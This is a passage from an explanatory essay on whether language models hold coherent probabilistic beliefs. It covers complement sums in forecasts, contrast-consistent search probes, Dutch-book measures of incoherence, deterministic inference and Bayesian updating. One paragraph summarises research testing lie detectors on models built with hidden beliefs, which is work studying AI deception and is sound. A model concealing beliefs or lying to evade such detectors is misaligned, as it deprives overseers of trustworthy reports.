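When Gemini has answered 35% to the plain Taiwan question and then gets the negated question in the same chat, its input includes the 35%. It can subtract this number from 100% and answer 65%. It could do the same if its first answer had been 12% or 90%, so the second answer shows that the model can do arithmetic but not that it had a view beforehand. A model can use its earlier answers to pass the other tests just as easily. For a paraphrase, it can repeat its last number. For nested events, it only has to avoid giving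 a higher number than its last one, because Filbry and colleagues always asked about the thresholds from easiest to hardest.

The noise in the answers also suggests that the models base later answers on earlier ones. If each answer were the same underlying credence plus a small random error, two answers would often fail to match, even within a single chat. Gemma's answers within a single chat obeyed the rules in 29 of 30 scenarios, so its later answers probably depended on the earlier ones. A defender of the coherent view could reply that Gemma's random errors are negligible, but then those errors can't explain why its answers contradict each other between chats.

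Using an earlier answer is compatible with having a view, of course. A person with a settled opinion about Taiwan also remembers what she said a minute ago. Reversing the order of the questions would help to separate the two explanations. If Gemini only subtracts, it might give these answers:

| Order in a single chat | First answer | Second answer | Implied chance of a blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
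| Plain question first | 35% | 65% | 35% |
| Negated question first | 88% | 12% | 12% |

Both pairs are coherent and would pass the test, but they are different forecasts. If Gemini had a settled credence of, say, 20% in a blockade, it should answer about 20% in either order. A small difference between the orders would still fit a vague view, since people's estimates also shift with what they have just said. A difference of 23 points would mean that answering in a single chat had made the answers coherent without revealing an underlying forecast.

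In a second test, the researcher could insert into the transcript a first answer of 60% that the model never gave, and then ask the negated question. An answer of 40% would suggest that the model relies on the number in the transcript. If the model instead answered that 60% looks too high and gave its own estimate, it would be drawing on something other than the transcript. This test is harder to interpret, because an assistant might stay consistent with a number it disagrees with if the transcript attributes that number to it.

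The cleanest design would show the model both questions but ask it to answer only one, chosen by a coin toss. The model would then know how the questions are related but would have no earlier answer to subtract from 1. If its average answers to the two questions summed to 1 across many such chats, the coherence would have to come from how it estimates the event. Filbry and colleagues report none of these three variations, so their results are consistent with both explanations.

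### Contrast-consistent search

Even the best of these tests relies on a prompt. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, and even on what the prompt leaves out, so no wording separates what the model believes from the influence of the context. Some researchers have therefore looked for a model's beliefs in its internal activity. As the network processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at each layer. A probe is a small, separate program that takes one of these lists and estimates something from it, such as whether the sentence is true.

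Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find beliefs by searching for coherence. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no answer key. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". The network reads both texts, and the probe turns the internal numbers for each one into a probability that the text is true. Call these *p*(yes) and *p*(no). Training adjusts the probe to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

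[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + [the smaller of *p*(yes) and *p*(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. If the probe assigns high probabilities to both answers, such as 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

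Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from the activity for each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could tell the texts apart by their last word alone.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth, which had already been trained on most of the questions. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This looked like what the third view predicts, that a model has the right information while its answers change with the prompt.

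However, the probe's coherence is not evidence that the model is coherent, because the loss trains the probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1. The method also suits settled facts better than forecasts, because the loss penalizes uncertainty. A probe that gave 0.35 to a blockade and 0.65 to no blockade would be coherent, but its loss would be about 0.12 (0.35²), and training would push the probabilities towards 0 and 1.

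### Other features that pass the same test

Many features of a network's activity other than truth satisfy the constraint, though Burns and colleagues assumed that few would. What most people believe is one example, since most people can't believe both a claim and its denial. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of sorting questions into two groups can satisfy the constraint perfectly. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even if models have beliefs, methods of this kind are unlikely to find them.

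The proof uses an irrelevant feature, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The two probabilities sum to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. The probe's answers agree with each other, but they depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

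The proof shows that such probes are possible, not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave movie reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes should have learned to tell whether a review was positive. Instead, their accuracy on this fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

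In a more realistic version, the prompt said that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was random, but the probes learned to predict it instead of the review's sentiment. Alice can't think a review is both positive and negative, so her opinions satisfy the constraint as well as the truth does. This is a particular problem for the third view because a language model represents the opinions of many people and characters, so a probe that finds a coherent set of opinions may have found those of someone in the text.

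Farquhar and colleagues also found that a standard statistical method with no consistency requirement gave much the same predictions as contrast-consistent search. Contrast-consistent search seems to pick up whatever difference between the texts is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that, once the researcher has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

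Training probes on statements labelled true or false doesn't fully solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with the internal activity of Meta's LLaMA 30B, using statements about animals, cities and other topics. The probes were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts, a topic not included in their training. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was only 37% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original, un-negated facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned some feature, such as whether the words in a sentence belong together, that correlates with truth in simple statements but is misleading in negated ones.

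### Probes since 2025

Later papers disagree about whether the probes or the models are at fault. *Truth is Universal* answered Levinstein and Herrmann with a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the weaker models are at fault. They trained simple probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six with the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 70B.

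Success only required ranking true statements above false ones more often than chance, which is a low standard. Still, if Bao and colleagues are right, the third view may hold for some models and not for others. A weak model may have no common representation of truth that covers both a claim and its negation, and therefore no coherent view behind its answers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the closest match to the third view. It compares six openly available models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. One test used negated statements about geography. Before this training, probes separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in all six models, but the models' answers often didn't. OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost everything, and Apertus leaned more strongly toward "True" for the false statements than for the true ones.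 After training on example dialogues, Apertus ranked every statement correctly, and OLMo 2 improved greatly. The information seems to have been in both models before they learned to use it in their answers.

However, a probe that learns only from negated statements can succeed without detecting whether they are true, by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and reversing the answer. Another of Laubrock's results suggests that the two untrained models represented little more than whether the city and the country belong together. When a probe that had learned from plain statements judged the negated ones, it tended to get them backwards, as if the "not" were missing. After the models were trained, the same kind of probe tended to get them right. The models may therefore have represented the geographical fact from the start without combining it with the negation.

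Laubrock also copied internal activity from the trained version of each model into the untrained one, to see which parts would improve the answers. In OLMo 2, copying the activity for the statement, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the improvement. Training had changed how this network represents a negated statement, and not only how it turns that representation into an answer. In Apertus, almost all of the improvement came from the activity for the words after the statement, where the network prepares its answer. This result fits the third view better.

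Training can also make a model worse at using what it represents. Probes could distinguish human-written from AI-written German texts both before and after the training, but the models' answers distinguished them less well afterwards, on average. A gap between internal information and answers can therefore also occur in models that have finished training.

It is hard to check whether a probe has found a belief, because researchers rarely know what a model believes. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models with known hidden beliefs, which appeared in their written reasoning and affected how they handled new tasks. Cooney then tested four lie detectors on them: two probes, a method based on token probabilities, and a judge that read the written reasoning. All four had worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. On the models with hidden beliefs, the probes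 and the token method did much worse. Only the judge did well, averaging 82% across true and false answers, partly because Cooney had verified the beliefs from the same kind of text. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Lying is different from contradicting oneself, but researchers can't use a probe that often misses known beliefs to settle whether a belief lies behind Gemini's forecasts.

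The probes that Bao and Laubrock used also separate true statements from false ones, but the third view requires a credence in something still uncertain. To support that view for the Taiwan questions, a probe would have to return probabilities for a blockade and no blockade that sum to 1, without being trained to do so, in the same separate chats where the written answers sum to 1.23. The researcher would then have to show that the model uses this internal estimate. Raising the estimate for a blockade should raise the model's written answer for a blockade in one chat and correspondingly lower its answer for no blockade in the other.

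## Why a deterministic model can still contradict itself

A language model can contradict itself even with all the randomness removed, and it may then do so every time someone asks. Randomness also produces some contradictions. Gemini gave its 35% and 88% at a temperature of 0.7, so the gap between them might be mostly chance.

### One output for each text

A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. "Will China blockade Taiwan?" and "Will China not blockade Taiwan?" are different texts, so they are different inputs. A deterministic model must give each question the same answer every time, but the two answers don't have to be consistent with each other.

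Consistency is a further condition on the function that the program computes. Write f(x) for the probability that a model gives in reply to question x. If g turns a question into a paraphrase and n turns it into its negation, a consistent model satisfies

f(g(x)) = f(x) and f(n(x)) = 1 − f(x).

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such conditions invariances and equivariances, two terms from mathematics. In an invariance, a change to the input leaves the output the same, while in an equivariance, the change produces a matching change in the output.

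Most deterministic ways of answering a set of yes-or-no questions are inconsistent. A model can answer a claim and its denial in four ways, and two of these, yes to both and no to both, are contradictory. For ten claims and their denials there are 4¹⁰ ways to answer, about a million, and only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, contain no such contradiction. Real models don't choose among these at random, so the count doesn't measure how often they contradict themselves, but it does show that determinism alone doesn't make a model consistent. Gu and Chen ran GPT-5.4-mini at temperature zero, and it still got all five related questions right in only 60.3% of question families.

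### A model that leans toward yes

A small mathematical model shows how a fixed rule can produce the same contradiction every time. Suppose that a network computes a score for each question, and that the logistic function turns this score into the probability of answering yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. Positive scores give more than that and negative scores give less.

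The score is the sum of two parts. The evidence, *c*, is positive if the network's information favours the claim. The lean toward the word "yes", *a*, is the same for every question. Evidence for a claim is evidence against its denial, so the score is *a* + *c* for the claim and *a* − *c* for the denial.

If *c* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.6, the scores are 1.1 and 0.1, and the probabilities of yes are 0.750 and 0.525. Both probabilities are above one half, so at temperature zero the model answers yes to both the claim and its denial every time. It does this even though it handles negation correctly, by reversing the sign of the evidence.

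The complement sum is 1.275. For any score, the logistic function gives probabilities for the score and for its negative that add up to 1. The two probabilities here can therefore sum to 1 only if *a* − *c* is the negative of *a* + *c*, which means that *a* must be 0. With the lean fixed at 0.6, the strength of the evidence decides what a user sees:

| Evidence *c* | P(yes) to the claim | P(yes) to the denial | Complement sum | Answers at temperature zero |
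|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 1.291 | yes, yes |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.525 | 1.275 | yes, yes |
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.401 | 1.233 | yes, no |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.083 | 1.057 | yes, no |

The yes/no answers conflict only when the lean is stronger than the evidence. Such a model will seem consistent about well-known facts and contradict itself about doubtful ones, although the lean is the same in both cases. The probabilities show the lean in every row.

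### Randomness is a separate matter

The same formula shows the effect of temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each answer independently, using the probabilities just given. The next table compares the leaning model with one with no lean, keeping the evidence at 0.5. A pair of answers is contradictory if the model answers yes to both questions or no to both.

| Lean *a* | Temperature | Chance of yes to the claim | Chance of yes to the denial | Chance of a contradictory pair |
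|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 75% | 52% | 51% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 62% | 38% | 47% |

Adding randomness to the leaning model roughly halves its contradictions, because a random "no" sometimes makes a pair of answers consistent. The model without a lean has perfectly coherent probabilities, but at temperature 1 it still contradicts itself in nearly half of all pairs.

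Random answers can therefore be consistent on average even when individual pairs of answers are not. The same is true of written forecasts, like those of the earlier forecaster whose stated numbers were sometimes five points off.

If an experimenter collects one answer per question at a temperature of 1, the two models in the table look almost alike, with contradictions in 51% and 47% of pairs. The difference becomes clear when each question is repeated many times. The leaning model answers yes to the claim 75% of the time and to the denial 52% of the time, for a total of 127%, while the other model's rates add up to 100%. Zhu and Griffiths asked their four older models to judge the same events repeatedly. The answers varied, most of all for events the models judged neither very likely nor very unlikely, but the departures from the rules of probability were systematic.

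### What training rewards

The usual training objectives do not require a model's answers to match. Pres and colleagues write out the two main objectives. When a model learns from example texts, training maximises the sum of log *p*(*y* given *x*) over the examples, where *x* is a text and *y* is the continuation that a person or another model wrote. When a model learns from rewards, training maximises the average reward for its reply to each prompt. Each term in either objective involves only one prompt, so a contradiction between the answers to two prompts is not penalised beyond any penalty for each answer separately.

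Training could still produce consistency indirectly. If every answer in the training data is correct, the answers agree with each other, and a network that reproduces them all will be consistent too. Pres and colleagues grant that consistency may emerge this way at a large enough scale, if the process that generated the data has regularities, the model is expressive enough and the data cover enough cases. They doubt that the last condition will be met, because developers have already used most of the text they can easily get and models still contradict themselves.

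Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that for some kinds of training text, even unlimited data would not stop a model from contradicting itself. In the example, two people each write half of a corpus. One always asserts a certain claim and the other always denies it, so neither contradicts himself. Their styles also differ somewhat, with the first writing formally, say, 70% of the time and the second 30%.

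A network that predicts this corpus as well as possible uses the style to guess the author. After a formal opening, the probability that the first author is writing is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The network therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal opening and 0.3 after an informal one. In each style, its probabilities for the claim and the denial add up to 1. But because the claim's probability depends on the style, a gambler can buy the contract for $0.30 in informal English, sell it for $0.70 in formal English, and keep $0.40 whatever happens. In general, if the first author writes formally with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the second with probability (1 − ρ)/2, the gap between the prices is ρ. (Dragonevskiy also gives ρ as the profit per unit staked, but that should be ρ/2 because the gambler trades two contracts.) Training on more text from the same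 two authors would only bring the network's probabilities closer to these values.

Dragonevskiy accepts that in the corpus, a text's style is evidence about who wrote it. But when the network answers questions from the public, the person asking chooses the style, and a network trained only to predict the corpus cannot detect that the situation has changed.

The theorem proves that perfect prediction and consistency across styles can conflict, but it gives no estimate of how much they conflict in the text that companies use. Chat assistants also get a good deal of further training after they learn to predict text. Dragonevskiy also tested four small open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, reading their probabilities directly from the next-token distribution so sampling played no part. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked,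 below the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for calling the problem negligible. Between a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format, the average profit on the same claims ranged from 0.02 to 0.15.

That pattern fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy noticed it only after seeing the results, and a model with less knowledge in Russian would also produce it. Part of the apparent coherence within a format is also suspect, because the two larger Qwen models put nearly every answer close to 0 or 1, whether or not such confidence was justified. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and about who was older than whom, but the median profit was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of claims. Dragonevskiy thinks the model's knowledge of these relations is uncertain. If so, the result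 resembles the small mathematical model, in which a lean shows up in the answers when the evidence is weak.

### Probabilities of sentences and probabilities of claims

A language model can break the rules of probability in the answers it gives, even though its predictions of text obey them. After every forward pass, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a proper probability distribution over longer texts. So nobody could make a Dutch book against the model by betting with it on which words come next.

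But these are probabilities that certain words will appear. The rules for words differ from the rules for what the words claim:

| Pair | As continuations of a text | As claims about the world |
|---|---|---|
| "It will rain" and "Rain will fall" | can't both come next, so the two probabilities sum to at most 1 | equally probable, so both may be 0.9 |
| "It will rain" and "It will rain or snow" | the longer text is no more probable, since it begins with the shorter one | the longer claim is at least as probable |
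| "Yes" after a question and "yes" after its negation | no rule connects them, because they follow different texts | must sum to 1 |

The last row matters most for chat assistants. In the small model, "yes" and "no" have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 after the plain question and about 0.52 and 0.48 after the negated one. Each pair sums to 1, as the axioms require of probabilities given the same text. The axioms don't require the two "yes" probabilities, 0.75 and 0.52, to sum to 1, because they are conditional on different texts. They are inconsistent only if we read them as credences in a claim and its denial.

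Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, claim to prove that every model that chooses its output from a distribution over strings (sequences of tokens) must strongly hallucinate. By this they mean that the model gives something a probability significantly different from any that a coherent distribution could give it.

The first argument concerns a sentence and its negation. Suppose that after the words "Tomorrow in Oslo", a network gives "it will rain" a probability of 0.02 and "it will not rain" a probability of 0.005. The remaining 0.975 goes to other continuations, such as remarks about a concert. The two probabilities add up to 0.025, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. They will add up to less than 1 whenever any other continuation has a probability above zero.

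The second argument uses logical truths. A coherent agent gives a probability of 1 to both "It is not both raining and not raining" and "It is not both snowing and not snowing", because both are certain. As alternative continuations of the same text, the two sentences can't both have a probability of 1, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

Both arguments show that a model's probability of writing a sentence is not its credence in what the sentence claims, and that treating it as one gives absurd results. But the network could still have coherent credences that are measured another way. Hofweber and colleagues take a model's credence in a claim from how it answers a question about it, ignoring replies that neither agree nor disagree, so remarks about a concert don't affect the credence.

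The small model with no lean is a counterexample to the stronger reading of the proof. Its outputs come from distributions over strings, and its probabilities of answering yes to a claim and yes to its denial always sum to 1. At temperature zero, it can contradict itself on such a pair only when the evidence is exactly balanced and the software has to break a tie.

The proof also predicts the wrong kind of error. If the incoherence came from probability assigned to other strings, complement sums would always be less than 1. That can't explain Gemini's 123%, or the sums of Qwen's written forecasts, which tended to exceed 1. Asher and Bhar's condition requires only that other strings have some probability. If that probability totals 0.0001, the divergence from a coherent distribution is hardly significant, but their definition requires a significant divergence.

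Asher and Bhar's own experiments support this. They told BERT and RoBERTa, two older networks, that there was or was not a car of a certain colour, then asked whether there was one. After training on question answering, the large versions made no mistakes, while the small ones mostly answered no. Asher and Bhar suggest that the large networks succeeded because yes and no were the only options, so no probability could leak to other strings. Limiting the options does remove that problem, but it doesn't remove a lean, since the leaning model also has only two options.

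Asher and Bhar had less success with sentences to complete, such as "A teacher is most likely teaching at a …" and the same sentence with "not". RoBERTa filled in the same word both times for 32 of 51 pairs before the extra training and for 10 after it. They then stopped using the network on negated sentences and instead subtracted each of its probabilities for the plain sentence from 1, which reduced the number of repeated answers to zero. For example, if Paris has a probability of 0.8 as the capital of France, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.05, then "not Paris" gets 0.2, "not Toulouse" 0.85 and "not Marseille" 0.95.

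This adds the missing condition, f(n(x)) = 1 − f(x), by hand. It works because the rule computes one answer from the other, so the network never has to give two answers that happen to match. The paper proves only that string probabilities can't serve as credences, though Dragonevskiy cites it as proof of why models contradict themselves over negation within a single context.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

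Commercial models sometimes give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. The usual explanation is that graphics chips do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The order can change the result because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, since the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

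Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, agrees about the rounding but attributes the varying order to changes in batch size. The company found that a forward pass gives exactly the same result if the server receives exactly the same set of requests. But servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the chip divides up long sums. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the answer seems to change for no reason. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) accepts this explanation and describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reduce the rounding error itself by storing a network's weights in 16 bits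 but doing the arithmetic in 32 bits.

These small differences change an answer only when two options are almost tied. In the small model, the scores for yes are 1.1 and 0.1, so rounding would have to lower the second score by more than 0.1 to turn a yes into a no. Willison (2025) notes that Thinking Machines published code that makes the open model Qwen3-8B fully deterministic. If a model run this way contradicts itself on a pair of questions, it will do so in the same way every time.

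### Contradictions as a guaranteed profit

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures most thoroughly whether contradictions persist when questions are repeated. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about stock returns, where related questions are easy to construct. Each prompt gave a model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock, divided by their standard deviation so that a typical daily movement was about 1. The model had to estimate the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range.

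There were four basic ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and at least 1. Four ranges have 16 possible combinations, but the one with no ranges is impossible and the one with all four is certain, which leaves 14 events. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, with the same instructions, for 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. Most of the prompts went to one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and there were 365,100 forecasts in total.

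To score a set of 14 forecasts, Andrews and Sarkar look for the best possible Dutch book. A gambler places a bet of size *bᵢ* on each event *i*, negative if she bets against it. The stated probability *pᵢ* is the price. Let *Mᵢⱼ* be 1 if event *i* happens when the return falls in range *j*, and 0 otherwise. Her profit in range *j* is then the sum of

*bᵢ* × (*Mᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

over all the events. She picks the bets that make her worst result as good as possible, with the sizes of the bets adding up to no more than 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly and exactly. Her worst result is the arbitrage profit. As de Finetti's theorem implies, it is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

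In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave these probabilities:

| Event | Stated probability | Gambler's bet |
|---|---|---|
| return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys one third of a contract |
| return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys one third of a contract |
| return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells one third of a contract |

The third event happens exactly when one of the first two does, so its probability should be 0.7833. The gambler pays 0.2611 for the two contracts she buys and receives 0.2722 for the one she sells. If the return is between −1 and 1, she collects one third and pays out one third. Otherwise no contract pays. Either way, she keeps about 0.0111.

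The profit also equals the smallest amount for which moving each forecast by at most that much can make the whole set coherent. Here, raising the first two forecasts by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would work. For a claim and its complement, the profit is half the distance between the complement sum and 1. It would be 0.115 for Gemini's Taiwan forecasts and 0.14 for the leaning model with evidence of 0.5.

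The contradiction in this example probably came from miscounting rather than a lean toward high or low answers. The three probabilities are 24, 23 and 49 sixtieths, and the prompt showed 60 days of returns, so the model probably counted how many past days fell in each range and reported the fraction. If it did, at least one count was wrong, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. Andrews and Sarkar picked the case because it was unusually incoherent, so it may not be typical.

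The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about a hundred times as much. A model would score about the same as Mistral Small 3.2 on a complement pair that summed to 1.4 or 0.6. Rounding can't explain even the lower figure, because the answers had four decimal places and rounding could account for at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B allowed a profit of at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 combinations of stock and date, and at least 0.01 for six.

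Accuracy differed much less across the models, with average Brier loss ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. Some models may have learned what happened on the dates in question during training, which could have improved their accuracy. This would not have made them less coherent, because a model that remembered the outcome could give each event a probability of 0 or 1 without contradiction.

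### The same wrong answers again

Most of GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions are not due to random noise. Andrews and Sarkar asked the model every baseline question five times at a temperature of 1, and all five answers were identical in 95% of cases. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book lowered the profit only modestly. If the errors had been independent and had averaged out to zero, taking the mean of five would have cut their typical size by more than half.

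It is unclear whether that holds for the other models, since each answered only once. Andrews and Sarkar also chose GPT-OSS-120B for the repeated questions partly because it seemed especially coherent in early trials. A model with a profit of 0.199 could give answers that vary much more, or it could make a much larger error each time.

If the contradictions were random slips, one would expect changes to the prompt to matter little. They mattered a great deal:

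- Printing how many of the 60 days fell in each range lowered the profit. Telling the model to count them itself, and then to adjust the result by judgment, raised it substantially.
- Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit a lot.
- Asking about an event and its complement in one prompt lowered the profit. Pairing events with a looser connection raised it.
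- Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to the level of rounding error.

The last result resembles what Filbry and colleagues found when they asked related questions in a single chat. In both cases, it is unclear whether the model has one underlying forecast or only makes its numbers consistent with each other.

Seven further versions of the prompt each added a remark from the user that had little or nothing to do with the stock. At least six of these remarks raised the profit by a statistically significant amount, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock, and when they said they had no expertise but had a gut feeling of 70%. In the worst case, the profit rose about tenfold.

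An optimistic user might know something, so a forecaster could reasonably raise the chance of a gain after such a remark. She would have to lower the chance of a loss by the same amount, however, and her forecasts would remain coherent. The remark about 70% is harder to accommodate, because it was the same whichever event the question concerned. Suppose that it pulls every answer 5% of the way toward 0.7. The probabilities of the four basic ranges, which should sum to 1, then sum to

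0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 × 0.7 = 1.09.

A gambler who sells a quarter of a contract on each range makes 0.0225, about ten times the model's usual profit. A pull this slight would be hard to notice in any single answer. It acts like the lean *a* in the small model, except that the prompt creates it. This is only one possible explanation for the increase, and Andrews and Sarkar don't report which bets produced the profit.

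The model also had more trouble with related questions about more than one thing. When Andrews and Sarkar added joint events, such as two stocks both rising on the same day, the profit went up. Part of this increase is automatic, since extra events can only give a gambler more opportunities. To account for that, they compared sets of eight events that differed only in how tightly the events were connected. The profit was higher for the tightly connected sets, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days. These differences are small in absolute terms but similar in size to the model's usual incoherence.

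All of these variations used GPT-OSS-120B, and all the questions were about stock returns that a model can estimate by counting. Forecasts about Taiwan can't be estimated that way, so the causes of incoherence may be different there.

### Noise and lasting incoherence in newer models

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, separated the two for seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The test uses the law of total probability, by which the probability of an event equals its probability in each possible situation, weighted by how likely that situation is. Suppose that a model thinks a news source is careful with a probability of 0.6. It gives the source's latest report a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The report should then have a probability of

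0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

Potash asked for all these probabilities in separate sessions and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The comparison uses log-odds, the scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. If the model said 0.80 directly, the gap would be 0.34.

For some of the items, Potash asked each question in three wordings. A gap that changes sign from one wording to the next counts as noise. A gap that stays on the same side counts as persistent incoherence. To estimate the persistent part, Potash averages the gap over the three wordings, squares it, and subtracts a third of the variance between wordings, because that much noise remains in an average of three. With gaps of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, nearly all of the average survives the correction. With gaps of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, nothing does. The real estimates pool 83 such comparisons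 for each model:

| Model | Average gap, first wording | Persistent part (95% interval) | Noise between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
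| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

(The first column averages over more items and ignores the sign of each gap. A few large errors count for more in the second, which is why it can be higher.)

Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, but averaging over several wordings would remove more of it for GLM than for Gemini. Four of the seven models have persistent incoherence that chance is unlikely to explain, although it is small for GPT-6.1 Sol. Except in GLM, a general tendency to answer too high or too low accounts for at most a sixth of the squared persistent incoherence. The rest differs from item to item, so a single correction for the whole model, such as setting *a* to zero, would not remove it.

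The probabilities of an event and its negation summed to 1 in almost every case. Gaps were also near zero when the prompt stated every number and asked for a straightforward calculation. Larger gaps appeared mainly when a model had to form its own estimate from verbal descriptions or combine several claims. These models are newer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro that gave Taiwan 123%, but the task was also easier because the prompt contained all the evidence.

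What Potash counts as noise can also include real inconsistency. Each wording got only one answer, so the noise combines random variation from sampling with any effect of the wording itself. If a model consistently gives different answers to "How likely is it that…" and "What is the probability that…", it is giving two credences to one claim. Distinguishing this from chance would take several answers to each wording. Andrews and Sarkar collected several answers from GPT-OSS-120B, but only for a single wording.

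## What wording does to belief updating

Bayesian updating requires a single prior for each hypothesis. If a model's credence in a claim changes with the wording of the question, the model has more than one prior for that claim, and Bayes' rule gives no way to choose between them.

### One report, two conclusions

Gemini's two Taiwan forecasts imply credences of 35% and 12% in a blockade. Suppose that satellite images then show ships gathering near the island, and that such images are four times as likely if a blockade is coming as if it isn't. The odds of a blockade after the images are the odds before them multiplied by four:

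- From a prior of 0.35, the odds go from 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 to 2.15, which is a probability of 0.68.
- From a prior of 0.12, the odds go from 0.12/0.88 = 0.14 to 0.55, which is a probability of 0.35.

A shipping company that reroutes its vessels whenever a blockade is more likely than not would do so in the first case but not in the second. Both calculations are correct and use the same evidence, so the difference comes only from the wording of the original question.

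The images also make the model less coherent. It would now give 0.68 to a blockade and 0.65 to no blockade, so its complement sum would rise from 1.23 to 1.33. More evidence of the same kind would eventually shrink the gap:

| Sets of images seen | Credence from a prior of 0.35 | Credence from a prior of 0.12 | Complement sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.33 |
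| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.07 |

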